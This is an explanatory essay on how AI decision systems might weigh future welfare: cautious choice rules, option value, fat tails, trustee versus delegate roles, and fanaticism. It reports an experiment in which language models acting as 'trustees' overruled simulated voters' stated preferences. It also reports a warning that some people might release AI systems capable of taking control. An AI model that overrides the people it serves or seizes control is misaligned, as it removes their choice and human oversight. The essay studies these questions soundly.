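If the ministry considers the two probabilities equally likely, it can average them to 0.8%. Approval then has an expected value of 20 QALYs, so the ministry approves. Under maximin, it compares the worst outcomes of approval and refusal, −9,900 and 0 QALYs, and refuses. It would refuse even if the chance of contamination were one in a trillion.

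Maxmin expected utility is a less extreme rule, designed for ambiguity. The ministry calculates each option's expected value under every probability it takes seriously, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest values here are −50 for approving and 0 for refusing, so the ministry again refuses. But if new research lowered the top of the experts' range below 1%, the ministry would approve. Evidence can therefore change the decision without ruling out the bad outcome, as maximin would require.

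The rule uses the lower of option B's two possible chances of success, 0.01%, so it favours option A at any discount rate above zero.

A decision-maker can also be cautious when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, describes a rule that gives less weight to the better outcomes of a gamble than their probabilities would. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

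worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

where p is the chance of the best outcome and r(p) expresses the attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.01%, so B is worth 100 QALYs, exactly as much as A, even if nobody doubts the 1%. The farm chemical is worth −59 at an agreed 0.8% risk, and the ministry would refuse it.

Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable. She argues that when officials don't know the attitudes of the people affected, they should assume the most cautious reasonable ones. Officials can't ask people who will live in 2150, so on her view climate policy should give a lot of weight to bad outcomes, though good outcomes still count and a precaution can sacrifice too much. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this risk aversion supports the precautionary principle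 better than ambiguity aversion does.

Attitudes to risk matter less when a choice is one of many. Suppose an authority could fund either 1,000 independent programmes like B or, for the same money, treatments like A that would yield 100,000 QALYs. One successful programme would yield 1 million QALYs. If each programme has a 1% chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is about 1 in 23,000. A system that judged each programme separately and cautiously would reject every one and miss a nearly certain gain. Funding many programmes protects against bad luck, but not against an error that affects all of the estimates. If the planners share a mistake and the true chance is 0.01%, the probability that all 1,000 programmes fail is about 90%.

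Cautious rules can also contradict each other, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson showed with the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate would harm animals that drink the water, a loss of 5, while the death of the lake would be a loss of 12. Scientists disagree about whether the lake needs the treatment to survive, would recover without it, or will die either way.

| Option | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies regardless |
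|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12 and the treatment's is −17. Minimax regret compares how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. The largest shortfall is 7 for doing nothing and 5 for the treatment, so this rule selects the treatment. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) places both rules in one family of conservative choice rules. An instruction to "be cautious" therefore doesn't determine whether an AI system should treat the lake.

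### The value of waiting

Part of the case for precaution needs no special attitude to risk. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that delaying an irreversible act can have a higher expected value than acting now if waiting brings information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea using the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming.

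Suppose a government can clear a forest now for a benefit of 10. There is a 20% chance that the forest contains something, such as the source of a new drug, that makes it worth 40 if left standing. Otherwise, it is worth nothing uncleared. Scientists will know next year. If they find nothing, the government can still clear the forest then, for a benefit of 9.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
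| Clear now | 10 |
| Preserve for good | 0.2 × 40 = 8 |
| Wait, then decide | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 9 = 15.2 |

Waiting is worth 5.2 more than clearing the forest, which is what an analyst would choose after comparing only the two permanent choices. The OECD calls this difference the quasi-option value.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) compares two definitions that economists use. The other definition treats quasi-option value as the gain from learning for a government that is already going to wait. Without new information, that government would clear the forest next year and gain 9, so learning is worth 15.2 − 9, or 6.2. The 5.2 figure is the better guide to whether to wait, because it includes the loss from clearing later. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) works out the general relation between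 the two.

Waiting is the better choice under a wide range of assumptions. If p is the chance of the valuable discovery, waiting is better than clearing now when 40p + 9(1 − p) is more than 10, which is true for any p above 3.2%. Preserving the forest permanently is better than clearing now only if p is above 25%. Experts whose estimates of p range from 5% to 35% could therefore agree to wait, and a government that used maxmin expected utility could also choose to wait.

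But waiting can be the worse choice. If clearing the forest next year were worth less than 2.5, the government should clear it now. It should also clear now if the scientists have less than about a 16% chance of settling the matter. At 10%, for example, waiting is worth 0.1 × 15.2 + 0.9 × 9, or 9.6, which is less than 10.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann 1985) pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information arrives whether or not development goes ahead. When people can learn only by acting, waiting teaches them nothing, and a small trial may be the better choice. In climate policy, both acting and delaying are partly irreversible, because a government can't recover what it has spent on cutting emissions or quickly reverse the warming that delay allows. The effect of uncertainty may also be modest in practice. A study of forests in Costa Rica, described by the OECD, found that uncertainty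 justified conserving more forest, but that ordinary valuation problems mattered considerably more.

### The dismal theorem

Maximizing expected value can itself require extreme caution if disasters are likely enough. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman, who had earlier argued for declining discount rates, asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in a future that might be disastrous. The answer depends on expected marginal utility, the value of that extra unit averaged over all possible futures. Under the formula behind the Ramsey rule, with μ = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth.

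The result depends on fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution. If people know its standard deviation, the chance of a result ten standard deviations below the mean is less than 1 in 10^23. If they must estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, the correct distribution is Student's t, which has fatter tails, and the chance is about 1 in 1.3 million. More observations make the tail thinner, but it stays fatter than a normal distribution's for any finite number of observations.

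On this logarithmic scale, the probability of a collapse shrinks as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. The value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so expected marginal utility is infinite. Weitzman kept it finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe. He showed in his dismal theorem that as this amount rises, the minimum falls towards zero and expected marginal utility grows without limit. The advice then depends less on the discount rate than on how much people would pay, which nobody knows.

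In reply, Nordhaus's *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) argued that fat tails alone aren't enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is c^k. The probability density is then proportional to c^(k − 1) and marginal utility is c^(−μ), so expected marginal utility is finite only if μ is less than k. The table gives expected marginal utility, relative to today's, for k = 3.

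| Floor on consumption | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of today's level | 2.98 | 397 |
| 0.1% | 2.998 | 3,997 |
| 0.01% | 2.9998 | 39,997 |

The floor hardly matters when μ = 2 but determines the answer when μ = 4. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found a k of about 4.2 for falls of more than roughly 15%, and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that with k = 3, the theorem would apply only if μ were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find. That threshold seems too high by 1, because his estimates describe the cumulative probability but his formula treats k as the exponent of the density. With the correction, the theorem still doesn't apply to recorded disasters at μ = 2, but the margin is small for the worst of them.

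Nordhaus also objected to infinite marginal utility itself, because it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit. Limiting marginal utility or damage removes this implication, but Weitzman had anticipated this and replied that the answer would then depend on where people set the limit.

The theorem does not determine which policy to choose, as Nordhaus pointed out. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their fat tail would be irrelevant to what we should spend. He suggests a practical check, which he illustrates with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners work out the safe distance for earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance, then repeat the analysis for rarer and rarer ones. If the distance stabilises, they can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400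 and 1,000, the answer depends on the tail. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman's later restatement, *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), is also more measured, concluding that people need to take the possibility of a climate catastrophe seriously.

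### Who precaution protects

Precaution protects whoever would bear the worst outcome, so it can favour present people as well as future generations. Under maximin, an authority would treat current patients and leave option B unfunded, since B's worst outcome is that those patients go untreated and the research fails. Under the same rule, the ministry would refuse the farm chemical to protect people who will drink the water in 50 years.

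An appeal to irreversibility doesn't decide the question in favour of the future either. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) observes that every loss is irreversible in some sense because time passes, and he distinguishes losing flexibility from losing something unique. The death of a patient while the budget goes to research is also a loss of the second kind, because that person can't be replaced.

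The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues that justice requires precautions against climate catastrophe. She compares the worst outcome of taking them, wasted money, with the worst outcome of not taking them, a planet barely fit to live on. The comparison is persuasive when the money would have bought luxuries. But if it would have paid for malaria treatment, the worst outcome of taking precautions includes deaths as well as wasted money.

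The discount rate also affects how far precaution protects future people. Under maxmin expected utility, the ministry refuses the farm chemical only if it discounts at less than about 0.8% a year. At the Treasury's 1.5% health rate, the lowest expected value of approval rises from −50 to 29 QALYs, so the ministry approves. Under maximin, it would refuse at any rate below 9.65%. In the forest case, if the possible benefit of 40 would arrive only in 50 years, waiting is better than clearing now at rates below about 2.1%, so a government that discounted at 3.5% would clear the forest. A system with a cautious rule but a high discount rate may therefore protect nobody beyond the next few decades.

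### Systems that can defer, ask or act reversibly

Besides answering yes or no, an AI system can often wait, ask an official, or take a smaller step that can be reversed. Its calculation should include these options, because a system that leaves them out makes the same mistake as the analyst who compared only clearing the forest and preserving it for good.

Suppose the health authority considers 1% and 0.01% equally likely to be B's true chance of success. At a discount rate of 3.5%, B is worth about 1,790 QALYs in the first case and 18 in the second. The system could instead recommend a first stage of the research that costs a tenth of the budget and reveals which figure is right. The authority would then continue with B if the chance is 1%, or spend the rest of the budget on A, gaining 90 QALYs, if it is 0.01%.

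| Choice | If the chance is 1% | If it is 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fund B in full | 1,790 | 18 | 904 |
| Fund a first stage, then decide | 1,790 | 90 | 940 |

The first stage has the highest average and never does much worse than A, but a system that followed maxmin expected utility would choose A, because A's lowest figure is 100 and the first stage's is 90. It would give up a possible gain of 1,690 QALYs to avoid a possible loss of 10. Minimax regret and expected value both favour the first stage. A designer who wants a cautious system that also tries to learn should therefore avoid a strict maxmin rule, or at least let the system accept a small, fixed loss in exchange for information.

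The logic of the first stage also applies to asking a person. The system should ask when the person is likely to know the answer and some plausible answer would change its recommendation. If every answer would lead to the same choice, asking only adds delay.

Deferring a decision can also be harmful. A ministry can put off clearing a forest for a year without much loss, but a donated organ lasts only hours. A system that treated deferral as the safe default would let people on the transplant waiting list die when it was uncertain, and a fixed limit on irreversible actions would have to count those deaths as irreversible too.

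## The case for letting people, not the system, set the weight

A designer who builds a discount rate, a prior or a cautious rule into an AI system decides in advance how much the future counts. Some people think the system should instead apply a weight that the people it serves have chosen, directly or through a public process, and should have no position of its own on the far future.

The main argument is that engineers have no special authority to set the discount rate. Well-informed people disagree about pure time preference, so an engineer's answer has no better claim to be adopted than anyone else's, and voters can't remove the engineer. The problem is more serious when many institutions use the same system. If one language model advises a thousand health authorities, a discount rate built into it replaces a thousand separate judgements, and a mistake in it affects all of them.

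The argument applies only to value judgements, such as how much a QALY in 50 years should count. An authority can decide that, but evidence has to settle whether option B, the medical research programme, has a 1% chance of success. Evidence also shows how unreliable that estimate is, though the authority can still choose how cautious to be about it.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists divide representatives into delegates, who do what people say they want, and trustees, who do what they judge to be in people's interest. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them.

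If patients tell the health authority that they want treatment this year, a system acting as their delegate recommends option A. A system acting as their trustee might recommend option B, because it predicts that the younger patients will be glad to have a cure in old age. Some proposals would combine the two roles by basing the recommendation on what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. This respects people's values in principle, but the system has to estimate what they would conclude, and that estimate is hard to check.

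### What changes when a model acts as a trustee

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles by having language models vote for simulated Americans. GPT-4o wrote profiles of 100 voters, of whom 39 were Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Four models, all now old, then voted on each person's behalf on ten contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as fluoridating water. Each policy also appeared in an opposite wording.

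As a delegate, the model simply predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, if the policy passed and if it failed. It did this for six consecutive five-year periods. The researchers combined the six scores, u_0 to u_5, using a weight α between 0 and 1:

u_0 + αu_1 + α²u_2 + α³u_3 + α⁴u_4 + α⁵u_5

The trustee voted yes if this total was higher with the policy than without it. The discount factor α applies to each five-year step, so at α = 1 all 30 years count equally. An α of 0.84 corresponds to a discount rate of about 3.5% a year, and an α of 0.5 to about 15%.

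In a second version, the model gave only a short-term and a long-term score, and the total was α × short + (1 − α) × long. A higher α favours the present in this version but the future in the first, so a designer who copied a value of α from one to the other could reverse the intended priority.

Fulay and colleagues also asked each model whether each policy would benefit society, without giving it a voter profile, and called the answer the model's default. The table shows how often votes on contested policies agreed with that default, and how the trustee role changed agreement with experts on the other five issues.

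| Model | Contested policies: delegate | Contested policies: long-term trustee | Change in agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% | +17 points |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% | +4 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% | about +4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% | about −7 points |

The last column's figures for the two GPT models are averages of the paper's per-policy rates. Average support across the models rose from 75% to nearly 100% for restricting carbon emissions, an expert-backed policy, and from 59% to 92% for increasing immigration to the United States, a contested one. The models supported both policies by default.

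The immigration figure partly depends on the wording. When the proposal was to reduce immigration, the share of votes against it rose from about 70% to 88%, a smaller shift in the same direction. Some trustee votes seem to favor whatever the question proposed. GPT-4o mini voted to allow genetically modified food in every case under one wording, and to ban it in 97% of cases under the other. Claude Haiku did much the same, so neither model's scores can be reliable estimates of anyone's long-term interests.

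The trustee role changed some people's votes far more than others'. Agreement with the models' defaults on contested policies rose from 19% to nearly 62% among Republican profiles, but fell from 92% to 86% among Democrats. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, and only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. A company that switched its system from delegate to trustee would therefore mostly overrule conservative and poorer users.

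Two of the simulated voters show that the weight on the future is only part of the reason. Maria is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude scored her short-term welfare at 55 with universal healthcare and 75 without it, and her long-term welfare at 70 with it and 50 without it. The trustee votes yes if α is below 0.5 and no if it is above, so Maria could determine the trustee's vote by choosing α herself.

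Margaret, also a Republican, believes in self-reliance and is in poor health. As her delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a state pension for everyone over 65. As her trustee, it scored her welfare at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term with the pension, and at 50 and 40 without it. The pension wins at every α, so letting Margaret set the weight on her future wouldn't stop the model from overruling her. The model has replaced her idea of a good policy with its own estimate of her material interests.

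Nobody can say whether the trustee served these people better, because they don't exist. The apparent gain on expert-backed policies is also hard to interpret, since the models' defaults almost always matched the experts' views. Both that gain and the bias on contested policies may result from the models drifting towards their defaults.

The experiment also concerns a fairly near future. Even at α = 1, the trustee ignores everything after 30 years and everyone except the voter, so it would give no weight to option B's benefits in 50 years. A developer could build a trustee that served living people devotedly but did nothing for future generations.

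### Immediate preferences already favour the present

The AI system isn't neutral between present and future welfare either. Companies commonly train language models on human judgements of single replies, such as ratings or choices between two answers. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this training favours what pleases people now over what benefits them later, a problem they call alignment myopia.

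Training on ratings that people give immediately after reading a reply works like a short time horizon, because effects that appear six months later can influence a rating only if the person foresees them. A student may prefer an assistant that writes the essay to one that teaches essay writing. Training on that preference makes the assistant more likely to write the essay, although neither the student nor the company chose a discount rate.

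Denton and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, review evidence of such effects on thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of control over their lives. They describe a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI increased productivity early on but the specialists gradually lost expertise. Other research they cite suggests that AI systems that flatter users can make them less willing to accept responsibility for a quarrel and repair the relationship.

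Giving a system a longer horizon doesn't help much if it optimises for the wrong measure. Developers of recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, first optimised for clicks and views, then turned to measures of long-term value. But they often measured that value by whether people kept coming back, which can also be a sign of addiction.

The paper is a review, and it describes training methods as only one cause of these harms. A change in someone's life over a year is also hard to trace to one feature of a model. Even so, the paper undermines the idea that a system can avoid choosing a time preference by giving people what they ask for, because the request may reflect a moment of impatience.

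Denton and colleagues would have developers state whose welfare a system promotes, over what period, and by whose values, rather than impose a single idea of the good life. One way to keep that choice with users is to have them set the weight in advance, at a calmer moment. For example, a student could tell a tutoring system in September to withhold complete essays, and the system could follow that instruction on the night before a deadline.

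### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

AI companies make some of these choices in public documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and conduct the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but acknowledges that Claude may not always match it. The constitution covers the main models on general release, and Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a hospital that bought a specialised system couldn't assume that the document described it.

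OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That gives them some of a trustee's discretion, although OpenAI also wants them to remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the five values that now underlie the Spec: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social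 and professional norms.

The word "foreseeable" doesn't set a horizon by itself, since some events 50 years away are easier to predict than next year's economy. But professional norms may supply a discount rate. A model that followed the usual practice of English health economists would discount QALYs at 3.5%, even if neither OpenAI nor the user had taken a position on future people.

The Spec also explains whose instructions take priority. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. So a health authority's developer could set a discount rate of 1.5%, and an official could ask to see the result at 3% too. Patients on a waiting list and people born after 2050 wouldn't be giving instructions, so the model would have to consider them under the headings of harm and care, or because an official told it to.

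Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. The choice between A and B is difficult because an official's instructions, concern for today's patients and concern for patients in 2076 may point to different answers.

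### Whose values would otherwise rule?

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns that many people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being across all sentient beings. If AI systems can be happy, and can produce more happiness from the same resources than people can, that sum might be highest in a future with few humans or none. Even if the public voted to keep humans in charge, Hendrycks suggests, utilitarians who thought AI systems would govern better might release systems capable of taking control. He considers it "profoundly undemocratic" for a view most people reject to guide the technology.

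His evidence is mostly about people. He lists personal ties between company leaders and the effective altruism movement, and cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, and it doesn't show how any deployed system treats the future. An unpopular moral view also isn't necessarily wrong, since opposition to slavery was once unpopular.

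AI Frontiers also presents an alternative called Eigenism, under which people care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. Eigenism is no more neutral about the future than utilitarianism. People in 2150 will have few connections with anyone alive today, so Eigenism would discount them heavily, much as Mogensen's argument from kinship does. The public might prefer that discount, but the democratic objection is a reason to ask them before building it into a system.

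Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems. They accept that future people matter, but they object to multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous number of future lives and treating the product as a neutral result. They argue that no present concern can compete with such a number, and that the calculation leaves out dignity and rights because these are hard to count.

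Some critics also think longtermists neglect dangers that arise through a long chain of events. For example, violations of rights might weaken democracy, which might leave governments unable to cooperate against a catastrophe. A longtermist could add that chain to a model, but only by guessing more probabilities. Rights themselves are harder to build into the model, because a system that only adds up benefits will sacrifice any present person once the future benefit is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill allow firm moral limits on what anyone may do for the future, but a designer would have to program those limits separately.

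Müller and Spielkamp want decisions to start from rights, with the people affected taking part. This would rule out some choices but wouldn't always settle how much weight to give future benefits. Two screening programmes might respect everyone's rights equally and differ only in when they prevented cancer. The authority would still have to decide how much the delay mattered.

MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, argue that AI systems will have large long-run effects whether companies make them obedient or ethical. By character they mean stable dispositions, so even a system that rigidly follows rules has a character. They imagine an AI that manages a company's logistics and notices suspicious orders of DNA samples and laboratory equipment. It does nothing if its developers trained it only to do its job, but contacts the authorities if they trained it to be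 a good citizen. MacAskill and Davidson don't claim that either approach is always right.

They take seriously the objection that competition and users' instructions will leave companies little room to shape an AI's character. They reply that users often have no settled goal, that markets exert little pressure on behaviour in rare crises, and that early systems shape what people expect from later ones. If people get used to AI as a pure instrument, companies will build AI to match. A discount rate could become entrenched in the same way, because officials who spend ten years receiving advice based on a 3.5% rate may stop noticing that someone chose it.

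MacAskill and Davidson do not measure the size of these effects. Their conclusion still applies to a system with no view on the far future, because omitting one is also a design decision. They suggest that companies could look for rules that a broad coalition of powerful groups would accept, which they call "compromise alignment". This might prevent conflict between governments, but patients and future people have little power and could easily be left out of the agreement.

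### Future people cannot vote

Only living people can vote on the discount rate, but they may still protect later generations. Frederick's 2003 survey suggested a rate of 1.2% a year, which would make option B worth about 5,500 QALYs. The public might therefore give the future more weight than the Treasury's headline rate implies.

Voters who benefit from a harm can also choose to ignore it. If people today enjoyed cheaper food from the farm chemical and gave no weight to anyone drinking the water in 50 years, they would approve the chemical in a fair vote even if contamination were certain. Constitutions protect minorities from majorities, and a government could similarly set a minimum level of protection for future people that no user of an AI system could remove. This would make the system less of a delegate, but elected representatives would set the limit in public, where others could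 challenge it.

### When the people served disagree

Even among the living, "the people's choice" may not exist until someone chooses how to combine their answers. Suppose the authority asks 100 citizens to set the discount rate, and 55 choose 12% while 45 choose 1%. Three reasonable methods give these results for option B, compared with option A's 100 QALYs.

| Method | Yearly rate over 50 years | Value of B in QALYs | Choice |
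|---|---|---|---|
| Take the majority's rate | 12% | 35 | A |
| Average the rates | 7.05% | 332 | B |
| Average B's value at each person's rate | 2.6% | 2,755 | B |

The third method gives the most influence to people with low rates, because B is worth 6,080 QALYs at 1% and only 35 at 12%. Two citizens choosing 1% would overrule 98 choosing 12%, and B would be selected. Averaging values is well justified when the uncertainty is about a fact, such as a future interest rate, but here the citizens disagree about what matters.

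The moral parliament that Bostrom discusses is meant for disagreements of this kind. Each moral view receives a number of seats, and imagined delegates negotiate on its behalf. Suppose 30 of 100 delegates count the future in full, the rest favour treatment now, and the parliament must allocate ten equal yearly budgets between programmes like A and B. If a majority vote decided each budget separately, all ten would go to treatment. If the delegates bargained, the minority might trade its votes on other matters for three research budgets.

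Delegates can't gain seats for their view by claiming that the stakes are higher, so two of them couldn't dictate the result as two citizens could under the third method. The parliament also doesn't require converting one theory's values into another's units, which may be impossible if one theory counts well-being and the other counts rights.

But someone has to decide how many seats future people get. If they were represented in proportion to their number, and there were 10^14 of them, the eight billion people alive today would hold about one seat in 12,500. If future people instead had one seat in a parliament of 100, it would seldom change a decision. The number of seats, like a discount rate, determines how much the future counts, so people who disagreed about the rate will disagree about the seats. Future people's representatives would also have to guess what those people want, so they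 would be acting as trustees rather than delegates.

People therefore still have to decide how much weight to give the future when they use a moral parliament, though it can make that decision easier to see. A health authority could publish the number of seats, explain it and review it every few years, as ministers have agreed to do with the UK discount rate.

### Choosing a default

Most users will never choose a weight, and leaving it unset doesn't make a system neutral, because language models show time preferences of their own in tests. For a single large decision, the system can often do without a default by reporting the weight at which its answer changes. For A and B, it could report the break-even rate of 9.65% and warn that this figure holds only if the 1% chance of success is right. Officials would then know that they need to agree on the evidence as well as the rate.

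People can't set the weight case by case when a system allocates organs within hours or makes thousands of small decisions a day. Such a system needs a weight beforehand, preferably from a public body that has consulted the people affected. Consultation can reveal problems that designers miss, as when patients warned about the UK's liver score in 2015. The body could publish the weight with its reasons, and let users see what would have happened under a different weight.

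A system can also warn people without overruling them. If an official sets a discount rate of 7% and asks for a plan to protect groundwater for the next two generations, the two instructions conflict, because benefits 50 years away hardly count at that rate. The system could point out the conflict, show the plan at several rates, and let the official decide. A strict delegate would instead apply the rate without comment, and a trustee might quietly lower it.

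## Should very small chances of very large value decide?

Suppose the health authority has settled the disputes described so far. Its officials have agreed to count later patients in full, and its analysts have corrected every estimate for noise. They then receive a new proposal, option C, which offers one chance in a trillion (10^−12) of 10^20 QALYs and otherwise yields nothing. The analysts know this probability as exactly as the odds of a fair lottery, and the benefit would arrive at once. C has an expected value of

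10^−12 × 10^20 = 10^8 QALYs

That is a million times the 100 QALYs from option A, the tested treatment. Yet if the authority funds C, this year's patients will go untreated, and almost certainly nobody will benefit. The authority would have to fund about 700 billion such programmes to have an even chance of at least one success.

Philosophers call choices like preferring C to A fanatical. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the view that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble with that probability of winning it better than the certain benefit. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on how valuable an outcome can be has to accept this view.

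### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return double its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses. He also refuses an offer of 2,000 times the contents, because he doubts the man has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^−16). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 10^18 happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

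The mugger wins by first asking for the probability and then naming a prize large enough to make up for how small it is. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes the original version, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the mugger instead threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

An AI system that reads funding applications or emails from strangers is vulnerable to the same trick, since anyone can add zeros to a claim. Suppose its designers, wary of overconfidence, never let it assign a probability below 10^−12. Any project claimed to yield more than 10^14 QALYs would then outrank option A. To resist the trick, the system must assign probabilities that fall at least as fast as the claimed benefit grows. Pascal did this while the mugger was still offering money, and shrinkage can have the same effect on extravagant estimates.

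Disbelief is a weaker defence when the claim is plausible. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's claim to magic powers with believable facts about the long-term future and a realistic but tiny chance that an everyday action, in this case buying the mugger a pint, will affect it.

### A chain of small trades

Rejecting C is harder than it looks, because a series of attractive trades can lead to something very like it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. He then keeps offering trades, each for ten times as many years at 99.9% of the previous probability.

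| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade seems too good to refuse, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

The same reasoning applies to any certain benefit. Suppose that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Then some larger prize at 99.9% is better than option A's certain 100 QALYs, some still larger prize at 99.8% is better than that, and so on. After about 27,600 trades, the chance of winning is below one in a trillion. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that X is better than Z whenever X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, the final gamble is better than A. Beckstead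 and Thomas call this conclusion recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism.

Anyone who rejects this conclusion must give up one of the two assumptions. One option, called timidity, is to give up the first and accept that at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. The other is to give up the second and allow preferences to be non-transitive.

Timid views have odd results even in cases without the devil. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of starting, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. Engineers change it so that when it starts, it saves 10,000 lives in 99% of cases and 999 in the other 1%. This is surely an improvement. They make 1,000 such changes in all, each saving ten times as many lives in the likely case and one fewer in the unlikely case. The final machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Beckstead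 and Thomas show that a timid view will reject the final machine in some case of this kind, and so must deny that one of the changes was an improvement.

Someone with non-transitive preferences could take every trade and still prefer the original ticket to the last one. But they could then pay a little for each trade, pay again to get the original ticket back, and end up with the same ticket and less money. An AI system that gives each option a single score can't have such preferences, because numbers have a fixed order, so its designers must choose between recklessness and timidity.

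### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are too unreliable to refute fanaticism. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people treat 1% as zero, their feeling that a one-in-a-trillion chance should count for nothing is weak evidence against fanaticism.

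His main argument relies on separability, the idea that things a choice can't affect shouldn't influence it. An authority choosing between A and C shouldn't have to find out how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Under some alternatives to fanaticism, it would. Suppose a system limits value by scoring a world that contains x QALYs in total, past and future, as

x / (x + 1,000,000)

This score can never exceed 1. If the rest of history contained nothing of value, A would add about 10^−4 to the score and C would add an average of 10^−12, so the system would choose A. If history already contained 10^15 QALYs, A would add about 10^−22 and C about 10^−21, so the system would choose C. The ranking changes when history already contains about 10^14 QALYs, even though neither programme affects the past.

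Other timid rules ignore known facts about the past, but Wilkinson shows that uncertainty about the past can still affect them. Suppose the analysts' uncertainty about history's total value follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, and that half of the probability lies within 10^14 QALYs of the middle. The chance that the world's total will exceed the middle value rises by about 3.2 × 10^−13 with A's 100 QALYs and by 5 × 10^−13 with C. C also gives a better chance than A of exceeding any other total, which decision theorists call stochastic dominance. Nearly every decision rule prefers a dominant option, so even an authority that rejects fanaticism would have to choose C.

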